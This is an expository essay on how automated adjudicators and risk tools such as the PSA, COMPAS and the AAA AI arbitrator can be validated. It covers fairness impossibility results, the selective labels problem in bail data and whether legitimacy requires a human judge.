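# Validating Automated Adjudicators, and Whether Legitimacy Requires a Human Judge

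## What an automated adjudicator is, and what validating one would mean

In adjudication, an outsider takes evidence and argument from the parties to a dispute or legal claim and gives a decision that binds them. Judges do this in courts, and arbitrators do it privately for parties who have agreed to accept the result. An automated adjudicator is a computer system whose output settles the claim, whether or not a human formally signs it. A decision aid is a system that advises a human judge, who then decides.

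The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a decision aid that some American courts use when deciding whether to release people before trial. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, an initiative that helps courts use the tool, explains how the scores are calculated. To estimate whether a defendant will miss court, the PSA adds up points for four facts: a pending charge, a prior conviction, a missed court date in the past two years and an older missed date. It then converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6. Similar sums produce a second scale for the chance of a new arrest and a warning flag for violence. The tool uses nine factors in all. A numerical estimate of how likely a person is to do something is called a risk score. A locally written table matches the scores to conditions of release, and the judge weighs the results with everything else in the case.

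The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announces a system that goes much further. The association, a non-profit body that administers private disputes, trained its "AI arbitrator" on past construction awards and expert-labelled examples. Both parties must opt in, file their claims and evidence, and confirm that the system has summarised them correctly. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues it. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says that "no case is decided solely by AI", and a human does sign every award. But the system is an elaborate decision aid only if arbitrators rewrite many of its drafts. If they nearly always sign what they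 receive, its output settles the claim and it is in effect an automated adjudicator.

### Predicting, applying a rule, weighing values

Validating such a system means producing evidence that its decisions track what they should, which depends on the judge's task. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested how fair people think machine judges are, using three short cases they wrote to give the judge different tasks. In each case, a 25-year-old named John Smith loses.

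In one of them, the police find four pounds of marijuana in Smith's car, and a court must decide whether to hold him until trial. The law requires the court to consider mainly the risks that he will flee or commit further offences. The court is predicting his conduct, and if it releases him, part of that prediction can be checked by whether he appears for trial. A single appearance cannot refute a 30 per cent estimate of the risk that he will miss court, so the check requires many cases. Among defendants to whom a sound tool assigns a 10 per cent risk, about one in ten should miss court. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk tools in criminal justice. They chose this subject partly because, they argue, missed hearings and new offences are comparatively clear benchmarks, whereas the legal correctness of an opinion is hard to measure at all.

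Even here the check is possible only in principle, because a court that jails Smith never learns whether he would have come back. The PSA's creators gathered 1.5 million past cases, but APPR reports that they could use only about half, because in the others the courts had detained people or the data were incomplete. A good forecast also doesn't settle the bail decision. Somebody must still decide whether a 20 or 45 per cent risk of flight justifies jail, and as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe, that choice is normative and can't be settled by data. Pure prediction is also rare in law. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, describe New York's bail law as based on flight risk alone, and add that few important kinds of dispute depend on a single metric.

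Smith has paid a camera shop $2,500 for a camera and says the lens arrived with a smudge. Both sides agree that a permanent smudge that discolours photographs is damage, and that damage entitles him to a refund. The arbitrator only has to apply this rule to the facts by finding out whether the lens has such a smudge. The correct decision is whatever the rule requires on the true facts. A technician could inspect the lens, but would only be answering the same question again, more reliably. No later event will show whether the arbitrator was right.

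Parties seldom agree on what the rule is. In 2013 the appeals chamber of the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia overturned the conviction of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief, because the prosecution had not shown that he "specifically directed" his aid toward the crimes. In 2014 the appeals chamber held in another case that the law did not require specific direction. Lawyers may be able to show that one of these readings was wrong, but only by more legal argument.

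The last case is a sentencing. Smith robs a bank and waves a gun at a teller, who, unknown to him, is in poor health and dies of a heart attack. He pleads guilty to manslaughter. The judge must choose a term between five and fifteen years based on the nature of the crime, Smith's character and history, and any great stress he was under, but the law does not say how to assess these factors. A correct sentence, if there is one, would give each factor its proper weight. Two careful judges might choose eight years and eleven years without either making a mistake that anyone could point to. Smith's conduct after release would test any prediction the judge had made about him, but it would not show how much blame he deserved.

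### Consistent and wrong

Reliability is the degree to which the same case gets the same result each time. Validity is the degree to which a decision tracks what it is meant to track. Suppose a shop allows refunds for 30 days, and a judge misremembers the limit as 14. If a hundred customers who complained on day 20 bring good claims, she rejects them all. She would do the same if they came back next month, so her decisions are perfectly reliable but all wrong. A colleague knows the limit but miscounts the days, at random, in one claim out of ten, so he gets about ninety right. If he heard each claim twice, he would reach the same result both times in only 82 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.9 for right twice, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for wrong twice). He is less reliable than she is, but a much better judge.

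Language models are not always consistent, though people tend to expect at least that of computers. Posner and Saran had OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, decide the same appeal 100 times, then repeated this later with the same seeds, the numbers meant to fix the element of chance in its output. The result changed in 24 of the 100 runs.

Consistency is also the easier property to test, which may be why it gets more attention. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), which concerns language models that grade the answers of other models, borrows a distinction from software testing. One test checks whether a verdict stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes, and another checks whether it changes in the right way when a relevant detail does. The paper argues that researchers who evaluate these graders have used the first test and neglected the second. The judge with the 14-day limit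 shows why that matters. Her answer stays the same when a customer's name changes, as it should, but it wrongly stays the same when the date of the complaint changes from day 40 to day 20.

### Human judges as the benchmark

When there is no outcome to check, researchers usually measure agreement with people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), for example, tests whether models track human judgments of what is reasonable. The law uses that standard throughout, and people vary in how they judge it. Agreement has some merit as a measure there because reasonableness draws on what ordinary people think. It is a weaker measure for most other legal questions, and weakest where judges disagree.

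Agreement with human judges can be a badly misleading measure, as the appeal that GPT-4o decided shows. Posner and Saran took the appeal from an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who gave 31 US federal judges a case modelled on Perišić's. In one version, the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent favoured upholding the conviction. About 40 per cent of the judges who read that version upheld it, and about 60 per cent reversed. Two judges drawn at random from a bench like that would agree 52 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 plus 0.6 × 0.6). A machine that reversed every conviction without reading the case would agree with a randomly drawn judge 60 per cent of the time, so it would appear to match the judges better than they match one another. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 of its runs, as the precedent indicated, and would agree with a randomly drawn judge 40 per cent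 of the time.

The group of judges was small. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so a reversal was not clearly a mistake. These percentages therefore don't show who had the law right. Posner and Saran conclude that there is no objective standard for evaluating the model, and they doubt there can be one while lawyers disagree about whether a good judge follows the rules strictly or departs from them when they would lead to a bad result.

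Some disagreement among judges reflects that dispute about what judging is, and some is just noise. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites, among other examples, Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan's finding that juvenile court judges in Louisiana imposed longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win. A machine that fully agreed with those judges would also have to impose longer sentences in those weeks. The best-known example, that parole boards grew stricter during a session and more lenient after a meal break, is less secure because Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard argued that the original analysis had overlooked other factors.

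Judges also make ordinary errors. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner described a test on choice of law, the question of which jurisdiction's law governs a case. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules without a mistake. A model scored on its agreement with the judges would have lost marks each time it was right and a judge was wrong.

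High agreement is also unreliable evidence of validity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that a family of graders built to be unable to detect the quality they were supposed to assess still reproduced 55 to 67 per cent of the labels in five public test sets. Replacing the human benchmark with a panel of models makes the problem worse. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three models scored legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with one another far more than the people did, but their agreement reflected a pattern common to models, not the human assessment.

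Validating a decision aid also requires evidence of whether it changes judges' decisions, because it affects outcomes only through them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges do, and what happens to decisions once judges see its advice. A tool can predict well but no better than judges do, or outperform them in a simulation but change nothing in court because they routinely override it.

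### Fair procedure and the right to decide

People who go to court care about how the court reached its decision as well as whether the decision is right. Procedural justice is the fairness of the way an authority reaches a decision, rather than of the result. Psychologists study it through people's own judgments. Tyler's co-written *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* defines the field as the study of how people evaluate procedures, as fair or unfair, ethical or unethical.

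Four elements recur in this research. Voice is the chance to present one's side of the case before the judge decides. Chen and colleagues recount that the legal theorist Lon Fuller thought this distinguishes adjudication from other ways of ordering society. Neutrality means that an unbiased judge openly applies the same rules to everyone. Respect covers courtesy and regard for people's rights. The fourth element, trustworthy motives, is the litigant's sense that the judge is sincerely trying to do right by the people in the room. According to Tyler, judges show this sincerity by paying attention while people speak and by acknowledging their concerns when explaining the decision, even one that goes against them.

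The last of these may be the hardest for a machine to satisfy. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* finds that courts' public standing depends most on whether people think judges are trustworthy and care about them, and less on voice and neutrality. A program can take a statement from every litigant and apply the same rule to all of them, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a program to have sincere motives. However, the finding comes from human courts, and people may want different things from a machine.

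"Standing with the public" is perceived legitimacy, people's belief that an authority is entitled to decide and that they should obey it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* calls this the descriptive sense and credits the sociologist Max Weber with a very influential account of it. Writers also use "legitimacy" in a normative sense, to mean the authority's actual entitlement to decide, whatever anyone believes. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025) frames the two senses as the questions of why people put up with others' power over them and whether they should.

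A court can be legitimate without being seen as legitimate, and vice versa. Imagine a judge who listens courteously to everyone and then rules for whichever side has bribed her. As long as the bribes stay secret, the litigants may go home content, believing in a court that has no claim on their obedience. An honest and careful tribunal, meanwhile, may be entitled to decide even though rumours of corruption have convinced everyone that it isn't. A machine could be in either position. Its designers could give it a polite hearing stage that has no effect on the result, or they could build one that decides better than any available judge and find that the public rejects it. Chen and colleagues accept that procedures people believe to be fair may not be, but they hold that litigants' satisfaction still has some value, since a justice system has to bring disputes to a close.

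Can anyone show that an automated adjudicator decides fairly, when most of its decisions have no outcome to check and reasonable criteria of fairness conflict? If someone did show it, would the person who lost still be entitled to a human judge?

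## Why no adjudicator can meet every fairness criterion

COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published by the investigative news organisation ProPublica in 2016, compared scores from 2013 and 2014 with what defendants did over the next two years. It treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new offence. Among defendants with no new offence on record, 45 per cent of black defendants had scored 5 or more, against 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who reoffended, 48 per cent of white defendants had scored 4 or less, against 28 per cent of black defendants. The report concluded that COMPAS was biased against black people.

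Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, describes Northpointe's reply, which grouped defendants by score instead of by outcome. On the reporters' own figures, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants who scored 5 or more reoffended, so a high score meant much the same thing for both groups. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, found the same pattern at individual scores. Among defendants who scored 7, for instance, 60 per cent of white and 61 per cent of black defendants reoffended.

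Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a data-processing error had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it lowers the share of high scorers who reoffended but barely changes the error rates that the reporters criticised. Both sides' calculations were roughly right, but they were measuring different things.

### Four criteria

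Suppose a court jails the people it expects to offend and releases the rest. A false positive is someone it jails who would not have offended, and a false negative is someone it releases who then offends.

*Equal false positive rates* means that, among people who would not have offended, the court jails the same share of each group. *Equal false negative rates* means that, among people who would have offended, it releases the same share of each group. The ProPublica reporters used these two tests. The tests are appealing because, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, harmless people in one group have done nothing to warrant higher scores than harmless people in another.

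*Calibration within groups* means that, in each group, a score matches how often people with that score offend. Of the black defendants with a 30 per cent score, 30 per cent offend, and the same is true of white defendants. Without calibration, a judge who wanted accurate predictions would have a reason to read the same score differently depending on race. Northpointe relied on a related criterion called predictive parity, which requires the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who would offend, to be the same in each group.

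Calibration is easy to abuse if nobody checks anything else. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a court that jails anyone whose risk score is above 30 per cent, and an official there who wants to release every white defendant. Black and white defendants reoffend at the same rate, 20 per cent. The official uses prior arrests to sort black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20 per cent. Every score is calibrated, but the only defendants jailed are the black defendants scored at 40 per cent.

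*Counterfactual fairness* concerns one person at a time. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. In one of their examples, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also like red cars, though they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer never looks at race, but its prices are unfair by this criterion, because a member of that race who bought a red car might have chosen another colour and paid less had she been of a different race. Changing only the race recorded in her file would not reveal this, so applying the criterion takes a causal model, an account of everything that group membership affects.

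### The theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a scoring method generally cannot be calibrated within groups and also have balanced errors. Errors are balanced, in their sense, when people who will not offend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who will. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group offends.

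The proof starts with a group of 100 people, 30 of whom will offend. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to 30. A perfect tool would give each offender a score of 1 and everyone else 0. A real tool gives the 70 harmless people some positive scores, and because the total is fixed, the offenders' scores add up to that much less than 30. Let *x* be the average score of the harmless people, and *y* the average amount by which the offenders' scores fall short of 1. Then 70*x* = 30*y*. In a group where 50 of 100 will offend, 50*x* = 50*y*. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, both equations can hold only if *x* and *y* are zero, which means prediction is perfect. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and the conflict disappears. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) gives a geometric version of this argument.

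Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

The problem is older than risk software. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests, and found that the definitions could not all hold at once.

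### The arithmetic of a yes-or-no decision

Courts jail or release people, whatever scores they use, and Chouldechova found an equation that governs any such decision. Let *p* be the base rate in a group of *N* people, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. Then *pN* people would offend, and the court jails *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them. For each one, it also jails (1 − PPV)/PPV people who would not have offended. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* harmless people in the group gives the false positive rate:

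FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups of 1,000 have base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. In both, the PPV is 0.6 and the false negative rate is 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would offend | 500 | 300 |
| Would not offend | 500 | 700 |
| Would offend, jailed | 300 | 180 |
| Would not offend, jailed | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Being jailed is equally good evidence of danger in either group, and the court misses the same share of offenders in both. But a harmless member of group A is more than twice as likely to go to jail. A more accurate court would narrow the gap between the two false positive rates without changing their ratio. If the PPV rose to 0.9 in both groups, the rates would fall to about 6.7 and 2.9 per cent, but their ratio would still be 7 to 3 because it depends only on the base rates.

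The same calculation accounts for most of the COMPAS dispute. In the data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and false negative rate in both groups as it had overall, its false positive rates would have been about 42 per cent for black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants, compared with the 45 and 23 per cent that the reporters found.

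The base rates themselves may be wrong, because the records show new arrests and charges, not new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If police catch a larger share of one group's offenders, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. A tool can then be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate that group's share of crime.

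A court can close the gap only by giving something up. In the example, it could keep the PPV at 0.6 and cut group A's false positive rate to 17 per cent, but it would then miss 74 per cent of group A's offenders instead of 40. Chouldechova calculated that doing this with COMPAS would raise the false negative rate for black defendants to around 70 per cent. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the PPVs differ, for example by setting a different cutoff for each group.

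Corbett-Davies and colleagues built a risk model for Broward County and used it to estimate the effects of different cutoff rules that would each detain 30 per cent of defendants. With a single cutoff, the court would detain 32 per cent of the black defendants who committed no violent crime afterwards, compared with 14 per cent of the white defendants who committed none. Equalising these rates would require a higher cutoff for black defendants, so the court would hold people to different standards because of their race. About 14 per cent of those detained would then be low-risk defendants whom the single cutoff would have released, and violent crime by released defendants would rise by an estimated 7 per cent.

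### Attempts to reconcile the criteria

The theorem's conditions all apply to the scores, while those in Chouldechova's equation all apply to the decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) shows that the scores can be calibrated while the decisions a court bases on them have equal error rates.

Suppose better data let the court jail 60 per cent of would-be offenders and only 25 per cent of harmless people in each group. In group A, 71 per cent of the people it jails would have offended, as would 35 per cent of those it releases. In group B, the figures are 51 and 19 per cent. If these percentages are used as the scores, everyone in group A gets 71 or 35 and everyone in group B gets 51 or 19. The scores are calibrated because each one equals the percentage of people with that score who would offend. A judge who jails everyone scoring above 45, regardless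 of group, has the same error rates in both groups.

Equalising errors this way breaks predictive parity, because being jailed now implies a 71 per cent risk in group A and a 51 per cent risk in group B. The cutoff also has to fall between 35 and 51 per cent. A judge who thought that jail required a risk of at least 60 per cent would jail only members of group A. The method also depends on the better data. With the original tool, the obvious way to equalise errors is to make the decisions for group B as inaccurate as those for group A. The court would then jail people in group B with a 39 per cent risk and release people in group A with a 40 per cent risk, which no single cutoff can produce.

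Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to the COMPAS scores and removed the racial gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. The method reassigns some scores at random, and the resulting decisions generally serve the decision-maker's aims less well than the best available ones. Pleiss and colleagues faced a stricter limit because they required the scores themselves to be calibrated and to have balanced errors. They could balance only one kind of error, or one weighted mix of the two, and the best way to do it was to ignore the tool's information about randomly chosen members of the group it predicted better. They doubted that anyone would accept such randomization in criminal justice, and a judge would probably struggle to explain it to a defendant.

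*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead assumes that people respond to the decision rule, and shows that a well-designed rule can then achieve both predictive parity and equal error rates. Chouldechova's equation implies that such a rule must equalize the base rates. Equal base rates would be welcome, but a court can't count on defendants reacting as the model assumes.

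Elzayn and Goldin (2026) accept the conflict between fairness criteria and measure its size in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. If a tool's scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, a weighted sum of the miscalibration between groups and the two error imbalances equals the tool's mean squared error multiplied by a number that reflects how unevenly the groups are spread between offenders and non-offenders. A change that leaves this error the same can only move unfairness from one criterion to another, but halving the error halves the total. A small total is only weak evidence of fairness, because imbalances in opposite directions cancel out.

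Kusner and colleagues argue that counterfactual fairness makes the conflict irrelevant. If belonging to a group affects whether someone gets arrested, they say, a fair decision should track some substitute that group membership does not affect, instead of arrests. The substitute's base rates are equal across groups, so the theorem's exception applies.

Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, points out that a decision rule built on the wrong causal model will be unfair in practice. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. If a black defendant had been white, he might have grown up on another street, gone to another school and never met the friend he was with when he broke the law. The judge has to decide how much of this history to change when imagining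 him as white.

It is also unclear whether counterfactual fairness escapes the conflict. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that it amounts to making each decision at the same rate in every group, though *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that. If Rosenblatt and Witter are right, the conflict remains, because Smola and Smola prove that scores with the same distribution in both groups cannot be calibrated when base rates differ.

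### Human judges

Neither proof depends on a computer. Chouldechova's equation uses only the numbers of people in jail and at home. If a judge who had never seen a risk score made decisions with a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both groups, the false positive rates would still be 40 and 17 per cent. Kleinberg and colleagues say that their result is equally true of "a system of human decision-makers". Their theorem about scores does not apply to a judge who never puts a number on risk, but Chouldechova's equation still does.

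Unequal false positive rates are poor evidence of prejudice. An impartial judge will usually produce them when base rates differ, and can produce them even when base rates are the same. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues show, if two groups have the same average risk but one has more people at the high end, a single cutoff will generally flag more harmless people in that group.

So failing one criterion cannot by itself disqualify a machine, because a human judge in its place would fail one as well. An objection has to compare the machine with human judges. If the judges in the same courthouse jailed fewer harmless people in both groups and caught just as many offenders, the machine would be worse. The theorem would not justify the difference, because it shows only that no adjudicator can satisfy every criterion, and some can still be much less fair than others. The comparison requires error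 rates for the judges too, which are hard to estimate because nobody knows what the people they jailed would have done.

### Cases with no outcome to predict

Some claims, like the one about the smudged camera lens, have a right answer even though they involve no prediction. In that case, a false positive is a refund for an undamaged camera, and the equation applies even if nobody can calculate the values in it. If one group of customers brings good claims more often than another, an arbitrator's errors cannot be balanced between the two groups by every measure.

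The theorem does not apply to sentencing when several sentences would be reasonable, because there is no single correct sentence against which to count false positives, and so no base rate or PPV. The usual standard is that the judge should treat like cases alike. Kusner and colleagues describe a formal version, called individual fairness, in which people who are similar by some measure of distance must get similar predictions.

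The difficulty lies in deciding how to measure whether two cases are alike. Suppose two people each rob a bank, and one robber's teller dies of a heart attack while the other's survives. The cases are alike if the law punishes people for what they chose to do, but very different if it punishes them for the harm they caused. Avoiding the impossibility theorem does not make such cases easier to validate, because there is less to count.

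### Who should choose

Mathematics can show what a court gives up under each criterion, but people must decide which loss is acceptable. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a criterion, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. A court cannot avoid the choice by adopting a long list of criteria, because Smola and Smola prove that however many a tool satisfies, it may still violate another. Their standard is demanding, since it treats any remaining difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, but their result does mean that no checklist can certify a tool as fair.

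*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests matching the criterion to the decision. For a screening test that only leads to a second look, equal false negative rates may matter most. For detention, equal false positive rates matter, since each false positive jails someone who would have done no harm. For a score that a doctor reads against a single threshold, calibration matters. This advice is sensible but does not settle the COMPAS dispute, because COMPAS produced a score for judges to use in detention decisions, so both calibration and equal false positive rates matter.

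No public body settled which criterion should apply, either. Eric Holder, while US attorney general, had asked the federal Sentencing Commission to study bias in the risk tools courts used at sentencing, but according to ProPublica, the commission said it was not doing such a study. Instead, the company that sold the tool defended one criterion and a news organisation argued for another, after the county had already scored thousands of people.

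Neither had the authority to choose the criterion. That choice divides harm between defendants who would not go on to commit a crime and the future victims of those who would. Legal systems already make such choices in public. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, for instance, means accepting that more guilty people go free so that fewer innocent people go to prison. A legislature seems the natural body to choose the criterion, with courts checking that the choice does not shift the errors onto an unpopular minority. In the United States, courts might also limit how the criterion is met, since a cutoff that differs by race invites a constitutional challenge.

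In practice, people much lower down often make the decision. Whoever writes the local table of release conditions for the Public Safety Assessment decides how many harmless people the court will detain to prevent one more crime, even if no one mentions fairness.

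## What court records can show when half the outcomes are missing

A court that jails a defendant never learns whether he would have returned for trial. Its records therefore have selective labels, meaning that earlier decisions determined whose outcomes were recorded. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, explains that this hampers any comparison between a machine and a judge because the defendants with known outcomes are the ones the judge chose to release, not a random sample.

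Suppose a judge hears 1,000 bail cases and releases 700 defendants, of whom 105 reoffend, a failure rate of 15 per cent. An algorithm given the same files would also release 700 people, but not all the same ones.

| | Algorithm would release | Algorithm would jail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 600 (72 reoffended) | 100 (33 reoffended) |
| Judge jailed | 100 (unknown) | 200 (unknown) |

If none of the 100 people in the lower left cell would have reoffended, the algorithm's failure rate is 72 out of 700, or 10.3 per cent. If all of them would have, it is 172 out of 700, or 24.6 per cent. The judge's 15 per cent falls within that range, so these records can't show which is better.

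The algorithm would jail 100 people whom the judge released, 33 of whom reoffended, and release 100 whom she jailed. It does better than the judge only if fewer than 33 of the second group would have reoffended if released. An analyst who tested the algorithm only on people with recorded outcomes would find that 12 per cent of those it approved for release reoffended (72 of 600), and might conclude that it did better than the judge. But that figure leaves out the 100 people whom the judge jailed and the algorithm would release.

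### Borrowing outcomes from similar cases

The simplest way to fill the gap is to use the outcomes of similar people who went free. If the 100 disputed defendants have similar records to the 600 whom both would release, an analyst can assign them the same 12 per cent failure rate. That adds 12 expected failures to the 72, so the algorithm's estimated failure rate is also 12 per cent.

Estimating jailed defendants' crime rates from those of released defendants with similar files works only if the two groups were equally dangerous or the jailed group was less so. But the judge may have jailed some defendants for reasons that aren't in the file. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, imagine that judges can see a gang tattoo that predicts crime but isn't recorded in the database, and never release a young defendant who has one. An analyst would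 give every jailed young defendant the crime rate of the released ones, none of whom have tattoos, and an algorithm that released them all would look much safer than it is.

An evaluator can check how wrong the guess would have to be to change the result. In the worked example, the algorithm loses its lead once 33 of the 100 would have reoffended, 2.75 times the borrowed rate. The algorithm therefore still wins if the judge's private knowledge could at most double the risk, but the result is uncertain if that knowledge could triple it. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring hidden facts that affect both the decision and the outcome makes evaluations misleading. Court records can't show how much those facts could raise the risk, so someone has to argue for a figure.

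There may also be no similar cases with known outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail even when the file contains everything the judge knew. If judges jail everyone with a certain kind of record, for instance, there are no released people with that record whose outcomes could be used for comparison. They propose using the experts' agreement instead. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes this method as assuming that a type of case would have turned out badly if several decision-makers consistently reject it. That is reasonable if the experts are right whenever they agree, but if they share a prejudice, the analyst would record it as fact.

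### Testing a stricter rule on a lenient judge's cases

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which doesn't require guessing what jailed people would have done if released. Suppose a second judge in the same courthouse hears 1,000 similar cases and releases 900 people, of whom 189 reoffend. The algorithm ranks the 900 by risk and jails the 200 riskiest, which leaves 700 free. Court records show what all 900 did, so an analyst can count how many of the 700 reoffended. If 100 of the 200 had reoffended, 89 of the remaining 700 did, a failure rate of 12.7 per cent. The first judge also released 700 people out of 1,000, and her failure rate was 15 per cent.

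Court records show what jailing a released defendant would have prevented, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Contraction therefore only simulates jailing more people than the court did.

Comparing the two judges assumes that they had similar cases. In many courts, the judge on duty takes whatever comes in, which assigns cases almost at random, and economists treat this as a natural experiment. The assumption fails if one judge works the shifts with more serious arrests, or if lawyers can steer cases to particular judges. Researchers usually compare judges within the same courthouse and period, and check that the recorded characteristics of their defendants match, but they can't check characteristics that weren't recorded.

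The lenient judge must also not be unusually perceptive. The 12.7 per cent reflects her decisions as well as the algorithm's, because she jailed 100 people before the algorithm jailed its 200. If she spotted the tattoos, the algorithm would do worse alone. Contraction also can't test a rule more lenient than the most lenient judge, which is a serious limit for anyone who hopes that a machine would let courts jail far fewer people. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* calls contraction a heuristic and instead works out formally what differences between decision-makers can reveal about missing outcomes.

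### The New York bail study

Kleinberg and colleagues applied this approach to New York City. Their data covered 758,027 defendants, arrested between 2008 and 2013, whose cases reached a release decision. Judges released 73.6 per cent of them, and 15.2 per cent of those released missed court. State law let judges consider only that risk. The team set some cases aside for a later check and divided the rest into 443,751 for building a model and 110,938 for testing it. The model averaged many small decision trees and used age, current charge and criminal record, but not race.

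Judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released then missed court. This alone doesn't prove that the judges misjudged anyone. They might have known the risk but thought jail was so harmful that only a higher risk would justify it.

To separate the two explanations, the team looked at which additional defendants stricter judges jail. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the next fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more. If strictness only meant a lower tolerance for risk, and the model ranked people correctly, the extra detainees would all have come from the riskiest 12 per cent. Only a third of them did. The extra detentions cut missed appearances by 9.9 per cent. Using the model to select the extra detainees could have cut missed appearances by 20.1 per cent with the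 same number of detentions, or by the same 9.9 per cent with 2.8 points more defendants jailed instead of 6.6.

Those figures come from contraction. The study's best-known figures come from simulating a fuller reform, in which the model decides every case and frees some people whom judges jailed. For everyone the judges had jailed, the team used the outcomes of similar defendants who went free. In the simulation, the model could either reduce missed appearances by 24.7 per cent at the same jailing rate, or cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4 to 15.4 per cent with no more missed appearances.

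They then made the borrowed outcomes much worse. At the extreme, they assumed that every defendant whom even the most lenient judges would jail would miss court. That left about 58 per cent of the first gain and 44 per cent of the second, which means roughly 14 per cent fewer missed appearances or 18 per cent fewer people in jail. The test was harsh but not the harshest possible, because they still treated the people lenient judges released as a fair guide to similar people stricter judges jailed.

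There is some evidence for that assumption. If the lenient judges had been especially perceptive, the people they released would have been safer than people with similar records released by other judges. But a model trained only on the lenient judges' releases accurately predicted the outcomes of the stricter judges' releases.

The study's most interesting test was whether judges make good use of what they see in the courtroom. The team trained another model to imitate the judges, using only the files and no information about who later missed court. The files don't record demeanour or tattoos, so real judges should outperform this model if they use such things well. Instead, the model outperformed the judges, achieving about half the improvement that the risk model did. On average, whatever the judges noticed beyond the file made their decisions worse. Some of it may still have helped, but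 not enough to outweigh the rest.

A replication used data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large American counties between 1990 and 2009. It estimated that an algorithm's release decisions would lead to 18.8 per cent less crime (missed appearances or new arrests) at the same release rate, or 24.5 per cent fewer people in jail at the same crime rate. This evidence is weaker because the data didn't identify judges. The team therefore couldn't use contraction, which compares lenient and strict judges, to check the outcomes it had assigned to jailed defendants based on similar released ones.

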